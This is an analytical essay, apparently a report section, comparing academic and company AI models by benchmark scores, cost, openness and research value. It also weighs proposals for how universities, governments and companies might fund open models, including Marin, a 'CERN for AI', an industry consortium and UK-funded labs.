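Someone who wants a model to write a report or fix a program cares mostly about how well it does the job and what it costs. A scientist who studies how models work may learn more from a weaker model with public training data, and so may rank the same models in nearly the opposite order.

### Scores on one version of the Intelligence Index

The scores and costs in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* at the end of October 2026, when the firm was using version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. The openness column shows Openness Index scores.

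| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters (used for each token) | Openness | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google (company) | October 2026 | Not published | Closed | 59 | $7.76 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai (company) | 2026 | 320 billion (18 billion) | Open weights | 28 | $0.58 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (company) | 2026 | 27 billion | Open weights | 20 | $3.53 |
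| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI (university) | September 2026 | 375 billion (23 billion) | Fully open | 18 | Free |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA (company) | 2026 | Not listed | 83 | 14 | $0.56 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | EPFL and ETH Zurich (universities) | July 2026 | 70 billion | Fully open | None | |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam (company) | February 2026 | 106 billion (10 billion) | Open weights | None | |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI (university) | December 2025 | 70 billion | 89 | None | |
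| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Ai2 (nonprofit) | December 2025 | 32 billion | 89 | None | |
| Apertus 70B | EPFL and ETH Zurich (universities) | September 2025 | 70 billion | 89 | None | |

Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November and has since taken first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

The only academic-led model with a score is K2 Horizon, the largest of six that MBZUAI released together. MBZUAI (2026) says it published the weights, code, training data and method for all six. K2 Horizon scored less than a third as high as Gemini, while the best open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. Qwen3.8 27B scored slightly higher than K2 Horizon with a fourteenth of the parameters. But K2 Horizon beat NVIDIA's Nemotron, so the highest-scoring fully open model in the list came from a university.

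Only older scores exist for the other academic and nonprofit models. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* marks that model as deprecated and recommends K2 Horizon instead, and the leaderboard doesn't list Apertus 1.5. In April 2026, when GPT-5.5 led with 60, Sarvam 105B scored 18. Reports from that spring gave K2 Think V2 a 24. LLMBase's *ai2 Models* gives 13.9 for Olmo 3.1, and CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* gives 7.7 for the first Apertus. Neither site names the index version it used, but both list tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced in June, so their scores are probably comparable with Sarvam's.

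These scores can't be compared with those in the table. GLM-5.3, for example, scored 60 in August but 32 on version 5.0. Among the spring scores, a nonprofit's model scored nearly twice as high as a university model with more than twice as many parameters, and a university's model outscored a company's. Among developers with small budgets, then, the type of institution is a poor predictor of how capable a model will be.

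A single score also hides weaknesses that matter to users. Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam 105B a score of −60 on a test of factual knowledge, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. It did badly because it guessed at questions it should have declined to answer. It did relatively well on some multi-step office tasks, where it beat GLM-4.5-Air, an older Z.ai model with a higher overall score.

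### How much the gap matters

The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 6 points in April 2026 and by 27 in October. Much of the increase probably comes from the new tests. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows that open-weight models were already furthest behind on hard tasks. The top three open-weight models completed 43% to 46% of a set of difficult jobs at a computer terminal, while GPT-5.5 completed 61%. Version 5.0 gives more weight to long tasks of this kind.

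People who compare chatbots' answers see a smaller difference. On Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, had 1,454. Stanford HAI describes this as a gap of 3.4%, but a percentage of an Elo-style rating means little. The ratings are easier to understand as a chance of winning:

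1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−49/400)) ≈ 0.57

If Arena voters had to choose, they would prefer Claude's answer to GLM-5's about 57% of the time. Developers can tune a model to do well on Arena, so the true difference may be larger. Still, a good open-weight model is almost as useful to someone with a short question, though much less useful to someone who wants a week's work done. Companies built both models, and an academic-led model would presumably win fewer votes.

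### Price, languages and users

A model with free weights can still be expensive to use. In April, the leading open-weight models cost between a sixth and a half as much as closed models of similar ability. By the end of October, some closed models were both better and cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, on its medium setting, scored 38 at $0.17 a task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 32 at $5.01. The cost per task depends on both the price per token and how much text a model writes, so a model that reasons at length can be expensive even if its price per token is low.

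K2 Horizon is free to use, but Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists only one provider, which could start charging at any time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on its medium setting, matched K2 Horizon's score of 18 for 4 cents a task, and few businesses would choose a model to save so little.

For simple work, price hardly matters. Artificial Analysis' *Public AI* lists the smaller Apertus at $0.11 per million tokens. An A4 page holds about 670 tokens, so translating 1,000 pages would cost about 15 cents, counting both the original and the translation. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus for confidentiality rather than price.

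The strongest case for using academic models is in languages that companies neglect. Apertus's training text includes 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text is not in English. But training on some text in a language doesn't make a model fluent in it, and nobody has tested Apertus in most of these languages. The Intelligence Index is mostly in English, and Artificial Analysis separately tests only 16 languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each.

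The clearest success is in Romansh, where the smaller Apertus 1.5 model did far better than a much larger European model in the translation test described earlier. The Swiss team chose the raters, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The evidence for Indian languages is weaker because BharatGen and Sarvam have hardly tested their newest models on the same questions.

It is hard to tell how many people use any of these models. The Swiss AI page on Hugging Face shows 8,180 downloads for the larger Apertus 1.5 model, a count that normally covers the past month. Downloads don't equal users, because a whole government department can share one download and an automated script can download the same model hundreds of times. Ai2 (2025) says it finished 2025 as the top open model builder on Hugging Face's "heatmap", but that chart tracks how often an organisation publishes, not how much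 its models are used.

### Does Olmo 3.1 match Grok 4?

According to the highlights of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a nonprofit's model, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The highlights don't name the benchmarks. This table compares the Olmo results collected by LLMBase with those Artificial Analysis published for Grok 4 in 2025.

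| Test | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 66% | 54% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 76% | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 70% | 82% |
| AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 77% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59% | 88% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 6% | 24% |

Olmo scores highest on following instructions. Calling its results on the next three tests "comparable" is generous, since it made more than three times as many mistakes as Grok 4 on the AIME. Olmo is far behind on the two hardest science and knowledge tests.

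Olmo also scored zero on tests of long documents, tool use and work at a terminal. A zero can mean that the software failed to run properly, and some of the documents contain up to 100,000 tokens, more than the 65,500 that Olmo can process at once. But there is no sign that Olmo has these abilities, which companies now sell.

Stanford HAI attributes Olmo's performance to "pruning, deduplication, and curation alone", which leaves out post-training. Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1 by continuing Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. It reported gains of more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench. Without the IFBench gain, Olmo would have been behind Grok 4 on every test in the table.

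The size comparison is also uncertain. The 90-fold ratio implies that Grok 4 has about 2.9 trillion parameters, but xAI has published no technical account of the model. If Grok 4 is a mixture of experts, like most models that large, it uses much less than 90 times as much computing per token. The result is still impressive, because a nonprofit's model that can run on one well-equipped university machine comes within 10 to 16 points of a far richer company's model on short problems with clear answers.

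### What researchers can inspect

Researchers get the most from Olmo, the first Apertus and K2 Think V2, which share the top score on Artificial Analysis's Openness Index. MBZUAI describes K2 Horizon as fully open, but it isn't among the 14 models with that score. Artificial Analysis may have found something missing or may not have rated it yet.

Outsiders have checked some of these releases in more detail. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to three collections of pre-training text for Olmo 3.1, one with 5.5 trillion tokens for the main stage and two with 100 billion each for later stages. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades the public summaries of training data that European law requires, and it gave the Apertus summary an A and an A+ (AIAL, 2026).

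NVIDIA's models are almost as open as the universities'. Its Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67 on the Openness Index in December 2025, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL now scores 83. Artificial Analysis gives the newer model full marks for its weights and its account of the training method, the same as Olmo. Nemotron scores one point lower than Olmo, out of 18, because NVIDIA shares a large part of the data but not all of it. NVIDIA sells chips, so it can give this away at less risk to its revenue than a company that sells access to its models.

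Most companies have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores large AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The companies disclosed least about training data, compute, and the use and effects of their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

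Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added harder questions, for example on how developers acquire data, and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the average could have fallen even if no company had become more secretive. Stanford HAI's count of notable models still supports the wider pattern. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code and made the code for only four fully open source. In 2020, the two groups were about equal in size.

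### Discoveries that needed the training data

Several findings were possible only because a developer had published more than a model's weights. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models that seem to do arithmetic have learned a general method. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to models from the nonprofit EleutherAI and counted how often each number appeared in EleutherAI's published training text. In some cases accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. If a model had learned a general way to add or multiply, its accuracy would not depend much on how common a number is. Without the training text, the researchers could not have connected the models' errors to how often the numbers appeared.

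EleutherAI then built the Pythia models for this kind of study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models trained on text in a known order, with 154 saved copies of each. In one experiment, the team took a copy saved late in training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training text, and resumed training. The new version showed less gender bias on standard tests. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the team changed only the pronouns. The team also found that a passage's place in the training order had little effect on whether the model memorised it.

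Ai2's saved copies led to a result that is useful to developers. Companies often train small models on far more text than they need, because a small model that has learned more is still cheap to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) took copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo from different points in pre-training and gave them the same post-training. The copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens ended up more than 2% worse on several tests than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. Extra pre-training may affect larger models differently, but any developer can now check for this problem before paying for a longer run.

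Research on models without public data can go wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 mathematics models by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for Llama or Olmo. Many papers on reinforcement learning had used only Qwen models, so some of the gains they reported may not have come from the methods they recommended. Outsiders can't search Qwen's training text for the cause because it is unpublished.

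None of this required a frontier model, and most of the models in these studies were small enough for an ordinary university cluster. Some safety research needs stronger models, as Anthropic argues. Some of what developers publish seems to interest few people. The Swiss AI page offers copies of Apertus 1.5 from partway through post-training, which are mainly useful to researchers. It lists between 9 and 45 downloads for each.

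### Does openness lead to more research?

These examples can't show that openness increases research overall, because people may have chosen open models for studies they would have done anyway. Nobody seems to have run a proper test of this on AI models, but economists have found one in genetics.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied genetically engineered laboratory mice. Aghion and Dewatripont, who built the model of university and company research described earlier, co-wrote it, as did Stern, who studied scientists' pay. The chemical company DuPont held rights over two ways of engineering mice, limited how scientists could share the animals, and wanted a share of the profits from later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that let academic researchers use and share these mice much more freely.

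The agreements didn't affect mice that scientists had made in other ways, so the study could use those for comparison. For each mouse, the researchers counted later citations of the paper that had first described it. They then calculated:

effect = (change for DuPont's mice) − (change for the other mice)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all mouse research at the time, such as larger budgets. The result would be misleading only if something else had specifically affected research on DuPont's mice in those years.

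Citations of the papers on DuPont's mice rose significantly after the agreements. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that hadn't used those mice before, and from work on new topics. This fits the economists' theory that free access matters most at the start of a line of research, when nobody knows which direction will succeed.

The human genome is a second case. The company Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and restricted the use of its data until the project had sequenced them too, by 2003. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared those genes with ones that had always been public, and found that Celera's led to 20% to 30% less later research and product development. In a later study, Sampat and Williams found that gene patents had no such effect on average. A patent is a public document,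 so restricting access to data may do more harm than ownership does.

Both studies are good evidence for releasing AI model weights. A downloaded model costs little and is like a mouse that a laboratory can breed and share. The surge of papers after Google released BERT suggests a similar effect.

The case for also releasing the training data is weaker. Data helps only those who can search it or train on it, and few universities could repeat a training run the size of Apertus. Geneticists in 1998 had few substitutes for DuPont's mice. AI researchers can already choose among hundreds of open-weight models, so one more adds less. The first few fully open models probably helped research the most, and later ones add most when they can do something new. K2 Horizon may be one of these, because it is much larger than earlier fully open models.

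### What academic and company papers contribute

Models are only part of what the two sectors produce. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 years of AI papers by three kinds of team:

| Team | Citations and leading models | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers only | More likely than academic teams to be highly cited; several times more likely to produce a state-of-the-art model | Lower |
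| Academic researchers only | Lower for the typical paper, though they write most of the papers | Several times more likely to be unconventional |
| Both together | The most influential work overall | Below academic teams |

The differences remained after Liang and colleagues accounted for research field, team size, and the seniority and prestige of team members, so famous hires and popular topics don't fully explain why company papers get more attention.

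Some of the companies' lead in citations may come from compute and publicity more than from better ideas. University researchers publish nearly everything that works, while companies can keep minor results private, which raises the average citation count of the papers they do release. Companies can also publish a paper alongside a free model, and thousands of people who use the model then have to cite the paper.

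The novelty scores have a different weakness. They depend on how unusual a paper's combination of earlier ideas is, and many combinations are unusual because they don't work. But the finding agrees with Aghion and colleagues' economic model and with Jurowetzki and colleagues' study of researchers who moved to industry.

Teams that mix university and company researchers get the citations of company work but lose much of the novelty of university work. One likely reason is that the company decides which projects get its chips, and it has little reason to use them for an idea that is far from a product. A professor with a dual appointment may face the same pressure. Universities that want unusual research therefore have a reason to keep some of their own computing power, even if a partner offers them much more.

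## What universities should build: the competing proposals

A university with its own chips still has to decide what to train on them. Some researchers want universities to build large open models, while others want them to study small models or look for cheaper methods. Another proposal is for companies to share the cost of open models, which academics could use instead of building their own.

### Large open models as a public good

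Four leaders of Stanford HAI argue in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) that open science is a public good and that companies are retreating from it. They cite Meta's cuts to its research unit and Google DeepMind's six-month embargoes on papers. They want university research centres on several continents to share data, computing, models and professional staff. They admit that universities now lack the compute, the data and the right mix of researchers and engineers, so students can't learn to develop large models by working in a large team. They don't say what the centres would cost.

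Stanford's shared AI supercomputer has 248 H100s for more than 190 research groups, according to the university's *Research Focus*. A training run the size of Apertus would occupy the whole machine for nearly three years.

Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, builds large models with a small team and publishes its experiments while they are still running. Marin's guidelines for contributors set out the steps:

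1. A researcher opens a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes a change to the way the team builds models, and predicts its effect.
2. The researcher writes the code, tries a very small version of the experiment, and estimates the cost of the full one.
3. Colleagues review the code and the small result.
4. If they approve, the researcher runs the full experiment and posts the results on the page with the prediction.

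Preregistering experiments in public prevents researchers from adjusting their predictions after seeing the results, and it lets outsiders see the experiments that failed. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a predicted loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model. The finished model's loss was slightly lower.

The university was less suited to running the project day to day. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that most of the team had left by June 2025, leaving one full-time engineer and a few doctoral students as advisers. The training error kept jumping, and the engineer had to change the model's design partway through. The finished model still beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests. But Hall writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the project had more or less reached the limit of what one full-time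 person could do with borrowed infrastructure.

Marin then joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that aims to bring frontier AI to academia, and grew to ten full-time staff. Open Athena now employs all of them, although Liang, a Stanford professor, still leads the project. Gonzalo Benegas, an Open Athena researcher, told Bushwick (2026), in *Meet Our Team*, that he wanted to work on larger models with more people than an academic group has. When Hall fell ill before the team's biggest launch, the others managed without him, which would have been impossible a year earlier.

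That launch was in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion for each token, and learned from 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the compute to a foundation set up by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Pre-training finished on 5 November. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it took:

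6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is a little over a third of what Apertus took. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, it would cost about $5.7 million.

One objection is that a model like this will always be behind. Feuer (2026) estimates in *Post-Training in the Open* that Marin's previous model, Snowball, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Marin's openness was also slow to attract outside help. Snowball, released in October 2026, was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena.

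Dial (2026) answers the first point well in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. A model meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it is among the best, but one meant only to approach the frontier loses value gradually as its quality falls. Someone who wants to search a model's training data or retrain part of it doesn't need the strongest model available.

But the same answer weakens the case for spending more, since a much smaller open model might do just as well. The proposal depends on large open models enabling discoveries that small ones can't, and most of the discoveries described earlier came from small models. If researchers could use Marin's 535-billion-parameter model but still did nearly all such work on models the size of Pythia, universities would have little reason to build another large one.

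### A "CERN for AI"

Some Europeans want a far bigger public project modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. *CERN for AI*, a report by the think tank CFG, makes trustworthy AI the project's main goal and puts the budget at €30–35 billion over three years. CFG says that budget equals a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund.

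CFG bases its design partly on ARPA, a type of American research agency whose programme managers have wide freedom to start and stop projects. CFG's *the RAISE trilemma* gives the institution a central hub for basic research and a network of programmes across Europe. Companies could build on its results. The institution would publish its work where that was responsible and keep it secret where security required, so its models might not be fully open.

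Holger Hoos, a professor at RWTH Aachen, and Morten Irgens want one pan-European centre as independent and stably funded as CERN. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they write that connecting existing computing centres won't be enough, and that nobody should dilute the idea or attach its name to something else.

Even €35 billion might not last. CFG says that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year. If the centre's spending kept pace, and x was its spending in the first year, then:

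x + 3.5x + 12.25x = €35 billion, so x ≈ €2.1 billion

The centre would spend about €7 billion in its second year and €26 billion in its third. The fourth year would cost about €90 billion, close to the entire budget of Horizon Europe. These estimates are rough because chips from the first year would still be useful later. But CERN never faced the problem of rising costs to the same degree, because a particle collider can produce new results for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within a year.

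CFG responds that Europe must start earning money from AI and reinvesting it. That could work, but it would give the centre some of a company's reasons to build whatever sells. The proposal therefore depends on governments or customers providing much more money after the first three years. If costs keep rising at this rate and the centre's income doesn't keep pace, it will fall behind just as its first models are ready.

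The European Commission has so far chosen something narrower. In June 2026 it selected a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The model is to cover all 24 official EU languages. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that an Italian company, Domyn, leads the consortium, so this project isn't academic-led either.

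### Leaving the largest models to companies

Most academics already leave the largest models to companies, usually because they can't afford to build them. Nathan Lambert, a former Ai2 researcher, gives a better reason to work on small ones. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he predicts that companies will release many good small models but fewer and fewer near the frontier. He wants more research on how small models can complement the best closed ones and on what makes a model easy to adapt. Universities that stop building large models could take up this research, though Lambert isn't telling them to stop.

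This kind of research is cheap. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 small models to study how the gaps between a model's results on different kinds of text change as models grow. A model's average can improve while it falls further behind on one kind of text, so the average alone may hide a problem. None of the models in the main comparison took more than 10²⁰ calculations. Even if they had all taken that many, the total would be:

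255 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.43 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 18,000 GPU-hours, or about $58,000

Very small models can't do many of the things researchers want to study. Marin's Delphi project trained models of many sizes to test how well small runs predict large ones. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of those models, accuracy on tests stays near chance when training uses fewer than about 10²¹ calculations.

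The Delphi team gets around this in two steps:

1. It measures the probability that each small model gives to the right answer, and extends the trend to larger models. This probability can rise from 10% to 20% while the model still prefers a wrong answer, so it shows progress that the test score misses.
2. It uses results from other models to convert the predicted probability into a predicted test score.

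The first step can be very accurate. Hall reports that Delphi's formulas predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. The second step needs models that already have the ability in question, so someone has to build them and let outsiders test them.

Getting past the threshold is inexpensive for ordinary tests. A run of 10²¹ calculations takes about 700 GPU-hours and costs about $2,300. The threshold is probably much higher for tasks that take an agent hours, and companies now care most about those tasks.

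Small-scale research therefore depends on its findings also holding for large models and on companies continuing to give academics some access to those models. Neither is certain. Training with random rewards helped one of Alibaba's models but did little for Llama or Olmo, so a result can fail to carry over even between models of similar size. If important findings about small models repeatedly proved wrong for large ones, universities would need their own large models or much better access to companies' models. Lambert's own forecast suggests that this access will get worse.

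### Sharing the bill among companies

Lambert proposes that companies that rely on open models fund them together. He expects a relevant model to cost billions of dollars, more than most companies can afford, but thinks many would pay a tenth of that, or a fiftieth if enough joined. In return, they could influence decisions such as the model's size, or get early access to it. Lambert says he hates consortia and would normally expect this one to fail, because training a model takes focus and a consortium has to please everyone. He still thinks a consortium is inevitable, because no single company has a lasting reason to give away its best model.

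The main difficulty is that anyone can use an open model, including companies that didn't pay for it. Suppose that a model costs C and n members share the bill equally. If the project would go ahead without a particular company, that company gets the finished model either way. It gains from joining only if:

b > C ÷ n

Here b is how much the company values early access and a say in the design. If the model costs $1 billion and there are 50 members, each pays $20 million. A company that values those benefits at $5 million should wait for the free release, even if the model itself is worth $100 million to it. Each company that leaves raises the price for the others, to $100 million each if only ten remain.

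A company could also spend the money on its own model. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that Arcee, an American startup, trained an open model with about 400 billion parameters for roughly $20 million. That is a fiftieth of the cost of the $1 billion model, and Arcee had full control. But the training used about half the venture capital the company had raised, so Arcee can't do this often without new income.

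Lambert replies that rising costs will eventually leave companies with no alternative. The consortium could also make membership more valuable by giving members the model six months before everyone else. But academics would then have to wait too, and the model would become less useful to them as the delay grew.

NVIDIA has tried a version in which one company pays most of the cost. NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition in March with eight members: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. NVIDIA and Mistral were to develop the first model together on NVIDIA's cloud service. The other members "may contribute" data, tests and expertise, and the announcement mentions no membership fee. A member that contributes little therefore costs NVIDIA less than it would cost a group whose members split the bill.

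NVIDIA does this partly to sell chips, but Lambert gives three reasons it might stop. Its models could compete too well with those of its biggest customers, those customers could reduce its profits by making their own chips, or NVIDIA could decide to keep a very successful model for itself.

A coalition member can also have more to gain from its own model than from the shared one. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, one of the coalition's founders, released Inkling, an open-weight model that scored 41 on the Intelligence Index at the time, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the open-weight model from the coalition's sponsor, NVIDIA, scored 38. Inkling's release is still good for people who want open models.

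The coalition hasn't yet released a model from the new family. NVIDIA expects the first, Nemotron 4 Super, in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* names six of the partners who helped build it, including only two of the coalition's founders, Mistral and Perplexity. The list may be incomplete, so the other six founders may also have contributed.

No university was among the eight founders. Under either arrangement, academics would get a strong model without paying for it, but they would have little influence over whether the companies published its training data. Lambert's proposal depends on enough companies deciding that early access and influence are worth more than their share of the cost. If the cost of near-frontier models keeps rising for several years and NVIDIA is still the only company paying for the coalition's training, that would be strong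 evidence against the proposal.

### Looking for cheaper methods

The British government is paying two university laboratories to look for cheaper ways to build AI. In the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, published in June 2026, Jakob Foerster of Oxford says Britain can't win "simply by trying to outspend the largest technology companies". Foerster's laboratory, BOLD (British Open-ended Learning and Discovery), works on new learning algorithms, AI that cooperates with people, and robots. The other laboratory, SOFAIR (Science of Fundamental AI Research), led by David Barber of University College London, works on new model designs that can run on widely available hardware.

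The two will share up to £60 million over six years, or about £5 million a year each. UKRI, the public body that funds British research, is giving each about £8 million at first and planned to release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. It doesn't appear to have announced the result.

They will also get computing time worth tens of millions of pounds. DSIT, the British technology ministry, values 160,000 GPU-hours at just over £500,000, or about £3 an hour, in *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026). At that rate, £20 million would buy over 6 million GPU-hours, about as many as Apertus took. The laboratories could therefore test a promising method on a fairly large model, though doing so would use much of their computing time.

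A training method that needs less compute won't necessarily help universities catch up with companies. If BOLD publishes a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, Google can use it too, and can use the savings to train a model ten times larger. Companies are also looking for such methods and can test far more ideas. The research could still be worthwhile if universities don't catch up, because hospitals and small businesses would benefit if good models ran on cheaper machines. The economic model of Aghion and colleagues also supports doing early research like this at universities.

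Marin's work suggests that training can be made much more efficient. Feuer reports that Snowball's base model used a tenth of Marin 32B's training compute and beat it on the tests Marin used when it launched the older model. Open Athena says its DNA model, MarinDNA, competes with a model 40 times its size after about 1,980 times less training. However, much of Snowball's reduction in compute came from its mixture-of-experts design, which companies already used.

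Savings can also shrink in practice. Marin's first large mixture-of-experts model should have been 6.7 times as efficient to train as the team's earlier design, but Hall reports that it was only 3.6 times as efficient on Google's older chips. The British plan depends on companies having missed much cheaper methods, and on those methods still working in large models. It would look like a mistake if the laboratories' best ideas lost most of their advantage when moved from small models to larger ones.

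SOFAIR is also developing an open "frontier foundation model" to test its ideas, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. The model would let SOFAIR check whether its ideas work at scale, but building it could take money and staff away from the search for new ideas.

### Britain's other bet: Cosine

The government also supports companies through Sovereign AI, a separate £500 million programme. One of them is Cosine, a London startup founded in 2023, which is building a model called Lumen Sovereign for banks, defence companies and public bodies that want to keep their data in Britain. Tech.eu reports that Cosine will train the model from scratch on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer.

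DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* puts the limit at 1 million GPU-hours per startup. If Cosine got the maximum, its computing time was worth about £3 million at the ministry's valuation, less than half the first payment to either laboratory. At the chip speed used earlier, 1 million GPU-hours is about a fifth of the compute used for Apertus. That is enough for a useful specialist model, but probably too little for a frontier one.

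| | Led by | Goal | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFAIR | University College London | New model designs for ordinary hardware | Recruiting its first doctoral students and postdocs |
| BOLD | University of Oxford | New ways for AI to learn | Brought five research groups together, held a launch event, and began recruiting senior researchers |
| Cosine | The company's founders | A British model for sensitive work | Signed preliminary agreements with at least 11 organisations; model still in development in late October |

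None of the three has yet produced what it was set up or paid to build. The University of Oxford reported that the launch event was for more than 350 people, but the size of the event is little evidence of the state of the research. Cosine's agreements are also weak evidence, since they cover help with the design and don't commit anyone to buying the model. When Vodafone joined in July, Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* reported that training was still to come. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, published in late October, described the model as still in development.

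Cosine aims to have its model ready by the end of 2026, while the laboratories have funding for up to six years. Cosine will probably produce results first, but that won't make it the better investment. The government can judge Cosine by whether customers pay for Lumen Sovereign and keep using it. It can fairly judge SOFAIR and BOLD by whether other developers adopt their methods, which could take several years.
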